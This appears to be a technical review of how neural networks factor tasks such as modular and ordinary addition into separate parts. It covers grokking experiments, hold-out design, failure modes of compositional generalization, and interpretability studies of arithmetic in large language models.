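Rydel trained networks on facts that left a law undetermined, then gave some of them one more fact that determined it. After 2,000 further passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers got 77%, 100% and 100% of the withheld facts right. Without the extra fact, they got 11%, 3% and 3%. In another experiment, a single fact joined two structures that the networks had learned separately. The number of correct comparisons between the structures, out of 80, rose from at most about 1 to at least 78. Many of the networks temporarily lost some of what they had learned.

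The theory also predicts when a network will learn each law. It breaks the error into independent patterns that shrink exponentially, and the patterns that the training facts constrain more strongly shrink faster. In one-layer networks, the typical time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to about 21,000 passes, and the median error of the predicted times was zero. An investigator can therefore tell a conclusion the network hasn't reached yet from one its data don't support. But the experiments cover only linear networks and additive laws.

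The same counting applies to the 25 pairs. A network that places all 15 numbers on one circle has 15 angles to set for the inputs and 15 for the answers. The 25 sums give only 24 different equations, because 0 + 3 and 3 + 0 give the same one, so at least six angles remain free, whereas a correct circle has only one free choice, its starting angle. A part for residues modulo 5 has only ten angles to set, and the pairs cover its whole table, so only the starting angle remains free. The 25 pairs are therefore enough for a network that already groups numbers by residue. For a network that treats the numbers as 15 unrelated symbols, they are enough only if training happens to favour the right solution.

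### New coefficients in modular arithmetic

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers on new combinations of coefficients. Each task has the form z = ax + by modulo 29, which gives 841 possible pairs (a, b). The network never receives a and b. It sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z, and has to predict each z from the examples before it. The researchers held out some coefficient pairs and, separately, some input pairs (x, y), so they could test all four combinations of familiar or new coefficients with familiar or new inputs.

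Six-layer networks solved tasks with new coefficients only if they had trained on about 256 tasks or more. Networks trained on fewer tasks could at best handle new inputs for coefficients seen in training. At 256 tasks, the ability to solve new tasks appeared and then faded as training continued, so a single test at the end would have missed it. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of task, with 256 held-out coefficient pairs and separate scores for familiar and new inputs.

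The researchers worked out which inputs each of two methods could answer and compared these predictions with the networks' answers. One method looks for an earlier example of which the new input is a multiple. If (1, 2) gave 18, then (3, 6) must give 3 × 18 = 54, which is 25 modulo 29. The other method combines examples. If (1, 2) gave 18 and (1, 1) gave 12, then (2, 3) must give 18 + 12 = 30, which is 1 modulo 29.

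The two methods should give very different accuracies on new inputs. Nonzero inputs fall into 30 groups whose members are multiples of each other, so with ten random examples the first method can answer only about 29% of new inputs. The second can answer all of them from two examples, provided they come from different groups. Four-layer networks began with the first method and switched to the second as the number of examples grew, while two-layer networks stayed with the first. Both kinds of network had learned to multiply, but the two-layer networks were poor at the addition that the second method needs.

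These results are a good example of how to test predictions, because each method specifies which inputs should fail. They aren't evidence that the networks treat a and b as separate parts, since neither method requires working out either coefficient.

### Held-out sums, and tasks that training doesn't split

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) used a stricter hold-out. Their transformer added numbers modulo 59, and letters could stand for the numbers, as in "b = 17, b + 19". When they removed a pair such as 1 + 3 from training, they also removed every version of it with letters. They held out about 30% of the pairs, and the network got 99.4% of a test set of these pairs right. It also got 99.6% right when letters appeared in positions where they had never occurred in training.

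Swapped copies can't explain this. Even if the researchers removed the two orders of a pair independently, so that 3 + 1 could stay in training when 1 + 3 was missing, about 30% of the held-out pairs would have no swapped copy in training, and the network must have got at least 98% of those right. The internal evidence also counts against that explanation, because the network used the same addition circuit for numbers and letters, and this circuit alone got 99.94% of all pairs right. Lookup and addition aren't independent, though, since the network has to look up a letter before adding it. The network needed to train on about a quarter of all pairs to generalize to new sums of plain numbers. To generalize to all sums of two letters, it needed at least one two-letter example for every five with plain numbers.

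By contrast, some tasks can be factored, but training doesn't find the solution. Power and colleagues' networks failed to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even though its three terms can be computed independently. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) built networks for such tasks from formulas, with one small network for each term and another to add the results. Given enough neurons, these networks can compute any polynomial of this kind.

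Ordinary training does much worse. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that trained networks generalize when the target has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), where each function takes one number modulo a prime. Multiplication fits this form because logarithms turn it into addition. Their experiments show a clear difference between targets that fit the form and targets that don't, but they haven't proved the conjecture. A hand-built factored network that works is therefore weak evidence about what a trained network will do.

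### Related moduli that improve together

Africa and colleagues trained their network to compute aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Accuracy rose from 13% to 80% when they made small values of a and b more common in the training data. The joint jump for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 came in a network trained on this kind of data.

The multiplication rule predicts that if the parts for 2, 3 and 4 are already perfect, accuracy on all four moduli should equal the accuracy of the part for 23 at every moment, including during this jump. The observations are consistent with this.

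The multiples of 39 also improved together, which is harder to explain. Since 39 = 3 × 13, a network with separate parts for 3 and 13 should solve 39 and 78 as soon as it can solve 13 and 26. A separate jump for 39 would suggest that the network learned 39 as a unit. The embeddings showed no clear structure for multiples of 23, 31 or 39 after the jump, so they don't help explain this.

Every modulus also occurred in training, so the joint jumps are evidence of shared learning but don't show that the network can generalize to a new modulus. A stronger test would leave out all examples with modulus 69 and check whether accuracy on it still rises when accuracy on modulus 23 does. Larger moduli would still provide training examples of all the answers from 0 to 68.

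### When an unseen combination isn't new

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that many positive results may be artefacts of benchmark design. Their networks apply several functions to a string in a given order and are tested on orders that never occurred in training. But two different orders can compute the same function. "Add 3, then add 5" has the same effect as "add 5, then add 3", so a network that has learned one as a single operation can answer the other without combining the two functions.

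To remove this shortcut, they used six random one-to-one letter substitutions, for which every sequence gives a different overall function. Networks trained only on final answers got 0% of unseen sequences right, even with just two functions, while networks trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) describes a similar contrast on 45 parity tasks, where networks that gave only the answer failed on held-out tasks that needed a single exclusive-or.

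With more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy rose from near zero when none had one to about 80% when all did. They counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. When they required a 95% match instead, accuracy on sequences classed as having no equivalent was 84%, because the stricter threshold missed many partial equivalents.

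The 1% threshold wouldn't work for modular arithmetic. Any two different tasks of the form ax + by modulo 29 agree on 29 of the 841 inputs, or 3.4%, so all of them would count as equivalent. The threshold has to be above chance agreement.

Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which is how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions diverged, including for networks that wrote out their steps. So a network may apply a function correctly only in the positions where it learned it. The functions run in sequence, so the results may not carry over fully to parts that work in parallel. But the objection about equivalents applies to any held-out set, and in modular addition the obvious equivalent of a held-out pair is the same two numbers in reverse order.

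### Rules for a hold-out that can refute factoring

A network can fail a test even when it has already learned the parts it needs. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and, during training, repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the training pairs. The new layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. Over that stretch, the training loss varied by less than 8%, so it gave little sign of progress.

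1. **Name the parts and predict the answers first.** For each held-out input, write down the expected answer, or the set of wrong answers that a missing part would allow.
2. **Remove a combination in every form.** Hold out swapped pairs together, along with any other expression that computes the same thing. If a random third of the table is for training, about a third of the held-out pairs will otherwise have a swapped copy in it.
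3. **Check what remains.** Every entry of each small table, every input number in each position and every answer should still occur in training.
4. **Add a test that one part should fail.** Remove an entry from one small table and predict which pairs will fail together and by what multiples.
5. **Score each residue separately.** If both residues can be read from the activations but the answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the step that joins them. Refitting the output layer on training pairs can check this, though not for answers that never occurred in training.
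6. **Use controls that can't split.** Train the same architecture on a nearby prime modulus, such as 13 or 17, and on random training sets of the same size. If the results are the same as for 15, they give no reason to think that the factors matter.
7. **Test throughout training and over several runs.** Generalization can come late, and it can also disappear.
8. **Decide in advance what would refute the claim.** For a network said to compute residues modulo 3 and 5, suitable results would be failures that don't follow either residue, or a patch to one part that changes both.

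## Why a network with separate parts can still fail on new inputs

Ablation can confirm that a network has separate parts, but the tests cover only particular layers and mostly use inputs like the training data. Predicting that the network will handle new combinations also requires assuming that the parts stay separate in later layers, keep working outside their training range, and can be combined in new ways. Experiments have found cases where each assumption fails, and each kind of failure produces different errors.

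### Separate inputs that mix again

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw one blurred spot at a position (x, y) in a square image. The networks received x and y through separate neurons, so the representation was factored before training began. The training images included no spots in a central square, although every x value and every y value occurred elsewhere.

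When the input specified a spot in the gap, the networks drew several spots, typically at positions from training that matched either the requested x or the requested y. This happened with several coordinate encodings. The output was roughly the sum of two others, one for the requested x with an average y and one for the requested y with an average x. Lippl and Stachenfeld derived the same form of sum for kernel models.

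In modular addition, a sum of votes can still give the right answer because only the highest total counts. An image has to be right at every pixel, so partial matches remain visible in the output. Here even the brightest pixel would be in the wrong place, because no training image has a spot in the middle of the gap, so no sum of them does either.

To find out where the coordinates mixed, the researchers measured how each layer's activations change when x moves slightly and when y moves slightly. Let g_xy be the dot product of these two changes, and g_xx and g_yy their squared lengths. The score

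1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

is 1 when the changes are at right angles and 0.5, its minimum, when they are identical. It fell gradually from layer to layer. A correctly drawn round spot away from the edges would score 1, so a correct output doesn't require this mixing.

Liang and colleagues found two fixes. In one, the network first turned each coordinate value into its own full-size image, and a penalty kept these images simple. The images came to look like stripes, and later layers could find where two stripes cross. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

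The other repair added images of single stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses centred on the right point, even in the held-out region. Adding a small number of ordinary spots from outside that region made it draw spots instead. For an image N pixels wide, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to N with stripes, but to N³ with spots alone. The stripes run through the held-out region, so they also provide examples in which those pixels are lit. The penalty worked without such examples, so their absence can't fully explain the original failure.

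Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, reproduced the failure on images 28 pixels wide. As they added layers to a convolutional network, the ratio of its error inside the gap to its error outside grew. In their alternative, the vector network, each layer replaces the fixed weight matrix with a library of simple components and searches for a small set of them that explains the current input. This search makes the network slower, but its error ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.16 with one to three layers.

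Another network in their results was too strictly factored. It multiplied a profile for x by a profile for y, and its error on a single spot in a new position was only 0.00002. With two spots, the error rose to 0.0073, probably because the separate profiles don't record which x belongs to which y, so multiplying them gives four spots. A vector network without this constraint had a higher error on one spot (0.004) but a much lower error on two (about 0.0004).

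In a test, re-mixing should produce answers that each get only one factor right, or blends of such answers. To check for re-mixing, an investigator who has found separate subspaces in an early layer should repeat the vary-one analysis in every later layer, on both familiar and held-out combinations. If the overlap between subspaces increases with depth, mainly on held-out combinations, re-mixing is a likely cause of the failure.

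### Parts that work only in the training range

A part can also stay separate but give wrong outputs outside the range it was trained on. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this with finite-state machines, which read one symbol at a time and are in one of a fixed number of states. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. A parity counter, for example, has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

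Some of these machines split into simpler ones. For example, a machine that adds a list of numbers modulo 6 is equivalent to a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3 running side by side. More generally, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows that a large class of machines can be built from modular counters and simple memory units. But in general, later units read the states of earlier ones, so the units are not all independent.

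A transformer usually has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it can't update the state one symbol per layer. Instead, it can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. For machines built from counters and memory units, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length, because attention can add up many symbols at once. For example, a single layer can compute parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input's length a shortcut. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of algebra to sort such tasks by difficulty and relate them to network architectures.

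Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. For every machine, the best network got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of 100 symbols from the training distribution. The researchers didn't try to find out which counters and memory units, if any, these networks had learned.

They then trained networks to track parity in sequences of 40 digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and tested them on sequences of the same length with different proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from half, except in a recurrent network, which remained perfectly accurate.

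The counting shortcut explains the transformers' failure. Most training sequences contain about twenty 1s, and only about one in eleven million contains 36 or more. But sequences in which 90% of the digits are 1s contain 36 of them on average. If the network has learned separately whether each familiar count is odd or even, it has had almost no training on a count of 36. The researchers tabulated accuracy by the number of 1s and found it was worse for rare counts, especially low ones. They suggest that low counts are harder because in training they occur mainly near the start of a sequence.

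A network with separate parts can still fail on new inputs if those parts rely on the same intermediate quantity. For example, a network that adds modulo 6 might have separate parts for the residues modulo 2 and modulo 3. If both parts start from the same running total, an unfamiliar total could make them fail together. An investigator can detect this by keeping the sequence length fixed and tabulating accuracy by each intermediate quantity the network might use. Testing only on longer sequences wouldn't show whether unfamiliar totals or unfamiliar positions caused the failures.

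Liu and colleagues fixed this failure by training the transformer to output the state after each symbol and by biasing its attention towards recent positions. The transformer then stayed accurate on longer sequences and on sequences with new proportions of 1s. Outputting the states isn't enough by itself, because the network can still count instead of using them.

### A part that gives a cheap partial answer

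In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. To find the parity of the whole series, a network only has to add the parities of the individual rearrangements modulo 2.

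Parity is a simple partial answer that rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. For a network that starts by guessing at random, learning parity reduces the cross-entropy loss by ln 2, which is 39% of the starting loss for three objects (ln 6) and 14% for five (ln 120).

Each model learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative mechanism, each layer combines the rearrangements in neighbouring stretches of the sequence into a single rearrangement for a longer stretch. In the parity-first mechanism, early layers compute the parity, and the model computes the rest of the answer by combining stretches in a similar way.

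| Test | Associative | Parity-first |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Parity and full order improve together | Parity comes first, then full order |
| Linear probes | Can't read parity, or can read it only in the final layer | Can read parity in earlier layers |
| Patching the start of the sequence | Deeper layers depend on longer stretches | The same, but some patches give answers with the wrong parity |
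| Longer sequences | Parity and full order fail at the same length | Full order fails first |

With three objects, the parity-first models represented the six orders as the corners of a triangular prism, with parity along one direction and a three-way distinction in the plane perpendicular to it. Although this representation is factored, the computation isn't fully factored, because the three-way part depends on parity. The six orders correspond to the rotations and flips of a triangle, and flipping the triangle reverses the effect of later rotations. The network can therefore compute parity separately, but it has to use parity to compute the three-way part.

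Both kinds of model were almost perfect on inputs up to about the training length, then failed abruptly on longer ones. The associative models usually generalized better. In the parity-first models, accuracy on parity stayed above 98% for longer than accuracy on the full order did. Li and colleagues suspect that these models compute the part of the answer that parity doesn't determine by a brittle heuristic or by memorization.

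The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. Models with the GPT-2 architecture split about evenly between the two, while models with the Pythia architecture tended to learn the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity-first mechanism if not. Training a model on parity beforehand made the parity-first mechanism more likely. For these comparisons, the researchers classified models by their accuracy at different lengths, without repeating all the internal tests. An investigator should examine the particular network, because another training run may have produced a different mechanism.

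Scoring the easy feature, parity, separately from the full permutation reveals this failure. A model that always gets the parity right but guesses the rest will find the correct permutation one time in three with three objects and one time in 60 with five, and all its wrong answers will have the right parity.

### Familiar parts that meet for the first time

A network can also fail on a new input by connecting its parts incorrectly. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which carry out a step, from routing, which determines which earlier results each step receives. They prove that a model that has identified these modules can combine them correctly on a new problem if training included a compatible example of every local connection the problem requires. Training examples that cover each module but not all of these connections don't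 meet this condition.

One experiment used 24 functions that transform strings of text. A language model first learned from worked examples that chained three functions. It then practiced on either single functions or chains of three during 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. On unseen chains of four, accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after practice on single functions and 42.6% after practice on chains of three.

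The chains of three are also similar in length to the test chains, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the connections. In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data, then put them back either alone or in chains. Accuracy on longer chains recovered well only when the functions were put back in chains. The models practised chains of the other functions in both cases, so a general lack of practice with long chains is less likely to explain the difference.

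An investigator can list which pairs of parts pass results to each other in each test problem and mark the pairs that never did so in training. If the connections between parts cause the failures, errors should be concentrated in problems that contain a marked pair, even when the network handles each part well alone.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) traced a failure between two sequential steps to particular layers. The model had to combine facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to give the birth year of Barack's wife, without writing down her name. Michelle is the bridge entity, the result of the first step (or hop) that the second step needs.

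The training data contained 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The network saw every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop example. Its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% was at most 9.2% when it had fitted the training data, but almost perfect after about 50 times as much training. Its accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

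The eight-layer network performed the first hop in its lower layers and had the bridge entity by layer 5. The upper layers then looked up the second fact. Training had rewarded storing a fact in the upper layers only if it appeared as a second hop, so those layers had no copies of the set-aside facts. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 contained the right bridge entity and the right second relation for these facts too, but the upper layers could not use them.

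The same architecture succeeded with set-aside facts when it compared two entities, for example by age. It looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and then compared them. The comparison task is therefore factored, unlike the two-hop task, whose steps form a chain. Parallel parts may generalize better because both lookups use the same stored facts, though two tasks can't show that they always do.

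If the second hop fails because its layers lack the facts, running the same layers twice should help. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved accuracy on the set-aside facts. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a transformer that ran its layers twice also learned to combine facts, but its accuracy was still far from perfect, especially on out-of-distribution questions. Changing the activations at the bridge entity's position, with no further training, almost closed the remaining gap. The stored facts were therefore largely usable, but the first pass had produced the bridge entity in a form that the second pass couldn't use reliably.

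*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that models succeed when they represent the bridge entity consistently across contexts. Whether looping helps also depends on the training data. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), looped models could answer out-of-distribution questions when two-hop facts were frequent, but not when there were only two or four two-hop sentences per single fact.

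General pretraining may not provide enough practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The models recalled single facts almost perfectly but got only about half of the simplest two-hop questions right when they couldn't write out the intermediate person's name before answering.

An investigator can find the fault in such a chain by testing each hop separately, then patching in the bridge entity's activations from a question that names the entity. If the answer becomes correct, the first hop had produced the entity in a form the second hop couldn't use. If the answer stays wrong, the later layers may not have access to the fact needed for the second hop.

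### Can a network generalize without visible parts?

Networks may also generalize without separate parts. Montero and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, concluded that a model's ability to produce new combinations can be largely unrelated to how well it separates the underlying factors. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a grokked network may not reason through the expected circuit, and that a network can acquire this circuit without grokking. In Li and colleagues' work, the associative models generally outperformed the models with a visible parity part.

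Pokel and Grewe removed the hand-built separation of x and y from their vector network in stages. The network's error on new positions was at first 1.31 times its error on familiar ones, then 1.56, 1.47 and finally 1.19 times, so it didn't need the hand-built separation to generalize. But even the last version had a library of reusable components, so this isn't evidence that a network can generalize without parts of any kind.

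An investigator can also miss a network's parts by looking for a different kind. An associative model has no separate part for parity, but it does divide the task by position in the sequence. It computes the combined effect of each stretch independently, then joins the results. A probe for parity would miss this division, even though models that divided the task this way generalized better than those with a separate part for parity.

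Liang and colleagues count a layer as factored if some invertible transformation of its activations, however complicated, separates the factors. Almost any layer that preserves both factors meets this definition, probably including layers in the networks that failed on new inputs. A more convincing example of generalization without parts would be a network that handles new combinations even though no intervention can change one aspect of its answer without changing the others. None of these experiments tested for that.

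## Applying the procedure to arithmetic in large language models

The networks discussed so far each learned one task from data that researchers controlled. A large language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, and ordinary addition has no modulus to factor. Addition can still split into independent subproblems, because a network can compute a sum's approximate size and its last digit separately, and the two together are usually enough to identify the sum.

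### Four ways to add 36 and 59

| Candidate | How it finds 36 + 59 | Has it factored the task? | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns with carries | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No, because the tens need the carry | Too small by 10 after a missed carry |
| Rough size plus last digit | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 | Yes | Wrong by 10 when the estimate is too far out |
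| Periodic features | Both numbers have positions on several circles, and the rotations add up | Yes, though the circles may repeat each other's work | Depends on which circles are weak |
| Many narrow heuristics | Rules such as "even plus odd is odd" each raise the scores of many answers | Only into many small, overlapping parts | No fixed pattern |

The second method works because consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because 95 is 3 away from the estimate and 85 is 7 away. An estimate that is off by less than 5 always leads to the right sum. If it is off by between 5 and 15, the answer is wrong by 10. If the estimate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about 79% of answers are right and almost all the others are wrong by 10.

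The tens digits alone don't give a good enough estimate of the sum. For 36 + 59, they give 30 + 50, and two last digits add 9 on average, so the estimate is 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, but the correct answer is 95. Over all pairs of last digits, this method is right only 75% of the time, so the path that estimates the size needs some information about the last digits of the inputs. The two paths are still separate parts because neither needs the other's result.

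### What training on text favours

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that pretrained models already store numbers in a form that suits this split. The number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, contain strong waves that repeat at intervals (periods) of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 depends only on a number's last digit, and one of period 2 only on whether the number is even.

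After fine-tuning (further training) on sums of two numbers up to 260, GPT-2-XL got 99.7% of held-out sums right. The same network trained from random weights got 94.4% right, and its answers were never off by more than 2. It had learned to estimate the sum without learning the exact last digit. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, got 54% right when trained from random weights, but 100% when it started with pretrained embeddings that stayed fixed. These results probably aren't explained by held-out sums appearing in the training data with their two numbers swapped, because the dataset is about the size it would be if it contained each pair in only one order.

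A wave in the embeddings is weak evidence on its own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained linear probes to read a number's residue from its embedding, and scored them from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For a transformer with 300 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of text, the scores were 96 modulo 2, 64 modulo 5 and 85 modulo 10, but close to 0 modulo 3, 7 and 9. An LSTM trained on the same text had stronger peaks, but probes on its embeddings did no better than chance.

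A peak shows only that the average embeddings of the residue classes differ. If the numbers within each class vary much more along the same directions, the classes overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient.

The usable residues come mostly from context. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random at the usual frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. When they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them to other texts, the score modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29.

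The way a model divides numbers into tokens also affects whether it learns residues. Separate experiments used transformers trained from scratch only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into tokens of up to three digits, each output token was a sum modulo 1000, apart from a possible carry. These networks developed almost perfect representations of residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance.

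After training on numbers written in base 15, probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly, but after training in base 16, no probe did better than chance. Fu and colleagues connect this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits 15 into the coprime factors 3 and 5 but cannot split 16. The theorem is only a rough guide, because it would split 1000 into 8 and 125, not 2 and 5. The probes also test only the embeddings, not the addition.

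### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced numbers through the layers of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B as the models added two numbers below 100. They modelled each number's activations as a straight line plus four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the shape a generalized helix.

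To test this description, they took the fitted helix for the first number in one sum and patched it into GPT-J while it worked on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing all of the number's activations. These results show that the line and circles matter together, but they don't show what each one contributes.

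In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the final position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock method, although they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. A helix fit the sum less closely in Llama, which may also use other methods.

A line alone would not be precise enough for addition. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, which explained 99.7% of the variance, and then added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

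### Changing the size or the last digit

Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the answer's rough size and last digit separately. They filtered waves out of each layer's contribution to the answer scores in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which was 99.7% accurate without filtering. Slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, carry the rough size, and fast waves carry the last digit.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From layers of neurons | From both |
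|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracies. Removing slow waves from the layers of neurons produced only errors that were multiples of 10, so the last digit was still correct. Removing fast waves from the attention layers produced only errors smaller than 6, so the rough size was still correct. A perfect lookup table, whose scores contain every frequency, would have kept giving the right answers. However, because the filters act on contributions to the output, they show that size and last digit reach the output separately, but not that earlier layers compute them separately.

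In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced two such paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, and gives a sum ending in 5.

The best causal evidence is a single example, from a text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, partly by using the same component for adding last digits 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the recombination rule predicts: 9 + 9 ends in 8, and the nearest year to 1995 that ends in 8 is 1998.

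The tracing is indirect because, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains, it takes place in a replacement model trained to approximate parts of the original. The swap, however, was made in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking the model how it reached an answer is not a substitute for tracing. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding the columns and carrying the 1.

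### Are the errors multiples of 10?

Undamaged models make the predicted errors. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random wrong answers would be off by a multiple of 10 only about a tenth of the time.

Column addition also predicts some of these errors, because missing the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85, which is 10 too small. A carry can be missed only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark used this to test the explanation in GPT-J, where 45.7% of the wrong numerical answers were too small by 10 and 27.9% were too large by 10. They rejected it because sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were too small by 10 than among the other errors.

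The same result counts against an estimate based only on tens digits, because such an estimate can be 10 too small only when the last digits add up to 14 or more. But a lack of statistical significance doesn't rule out a weak link, and the test did not cover answers that were too large.

The four circles of the helix can also explain these errors. In the simple model of the scores used for modular addition, with equal weights on periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the right answer scores 4. Answers off by 10 score 3.81, answers off by 20 score 3.31, and answers off by 1 score only 1.12, so errors of 10 should need the least noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's final scores most often repeat every 10 numbers. The scores also tend to fall as candidate answers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too small are more common than ones that are too large.

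### Weekdays, months and hours

Some questions asked in ordinary language do have a modulus. "What month is six months after August?" requires addition modulo 12, which a model could split into parts modulo 3 and modulo 4. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 as it would in an ordinary sum, gets 14, and converts 14 into February. It also doesn't rotate around a circle of 12 months, although earlier studies found such circles in language models.

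To show this, they found subspaces that carry the result and patched between the two kinds of prompt. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, whatever the original question was. These patches worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays, months and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. In the other direction, patching from the August question into an unrelated sum should produce 14. These patches worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too large by 100 as successes. Patching from questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum in the question, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

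When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, patching into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. The model can often add correctly and then fail to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts sums into months. A test for residues modulo 3 and 4 would have missed the parts this model uses, which follow the decimal system rather than the calendar.

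### Periods that overlap

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to directions at right angles to those of the other groups.

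The groups don't compute independent facts about a number. Its position on the circle of period 10 determines whether it is even and its residue modulo 5, and its position on the circle of period 100 determines its positions on all the others. An exact-remainder solution for the last digit would need only periods 2 and 5.

When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers, such as the months just before and after the right one. The simple model with all six periods predicts this. Without period 2, the right answer scores 5, answers off by 1 score 4.06, and answers off by 5 score 1.76. If the language model had found the last digit from periods 2 and 5 alone, removing period 2 would have left it unable to distinguish answers that differ by 5.

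The same calculation predicts the effect of removing each of the other groups. It assumes equal weights and ignores errors that are multiples of 100.

| Period removed | Margin | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 20 or 40 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 40 |

Errors of 100 need a separate explanation because all six circles return to their starting points after 100 numbers. The circles alone therefore can't distinguish 14 from 114. This fits the patching experiment, in which some answers were too large by 100.

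### Factored parts or a bag of heuristics?

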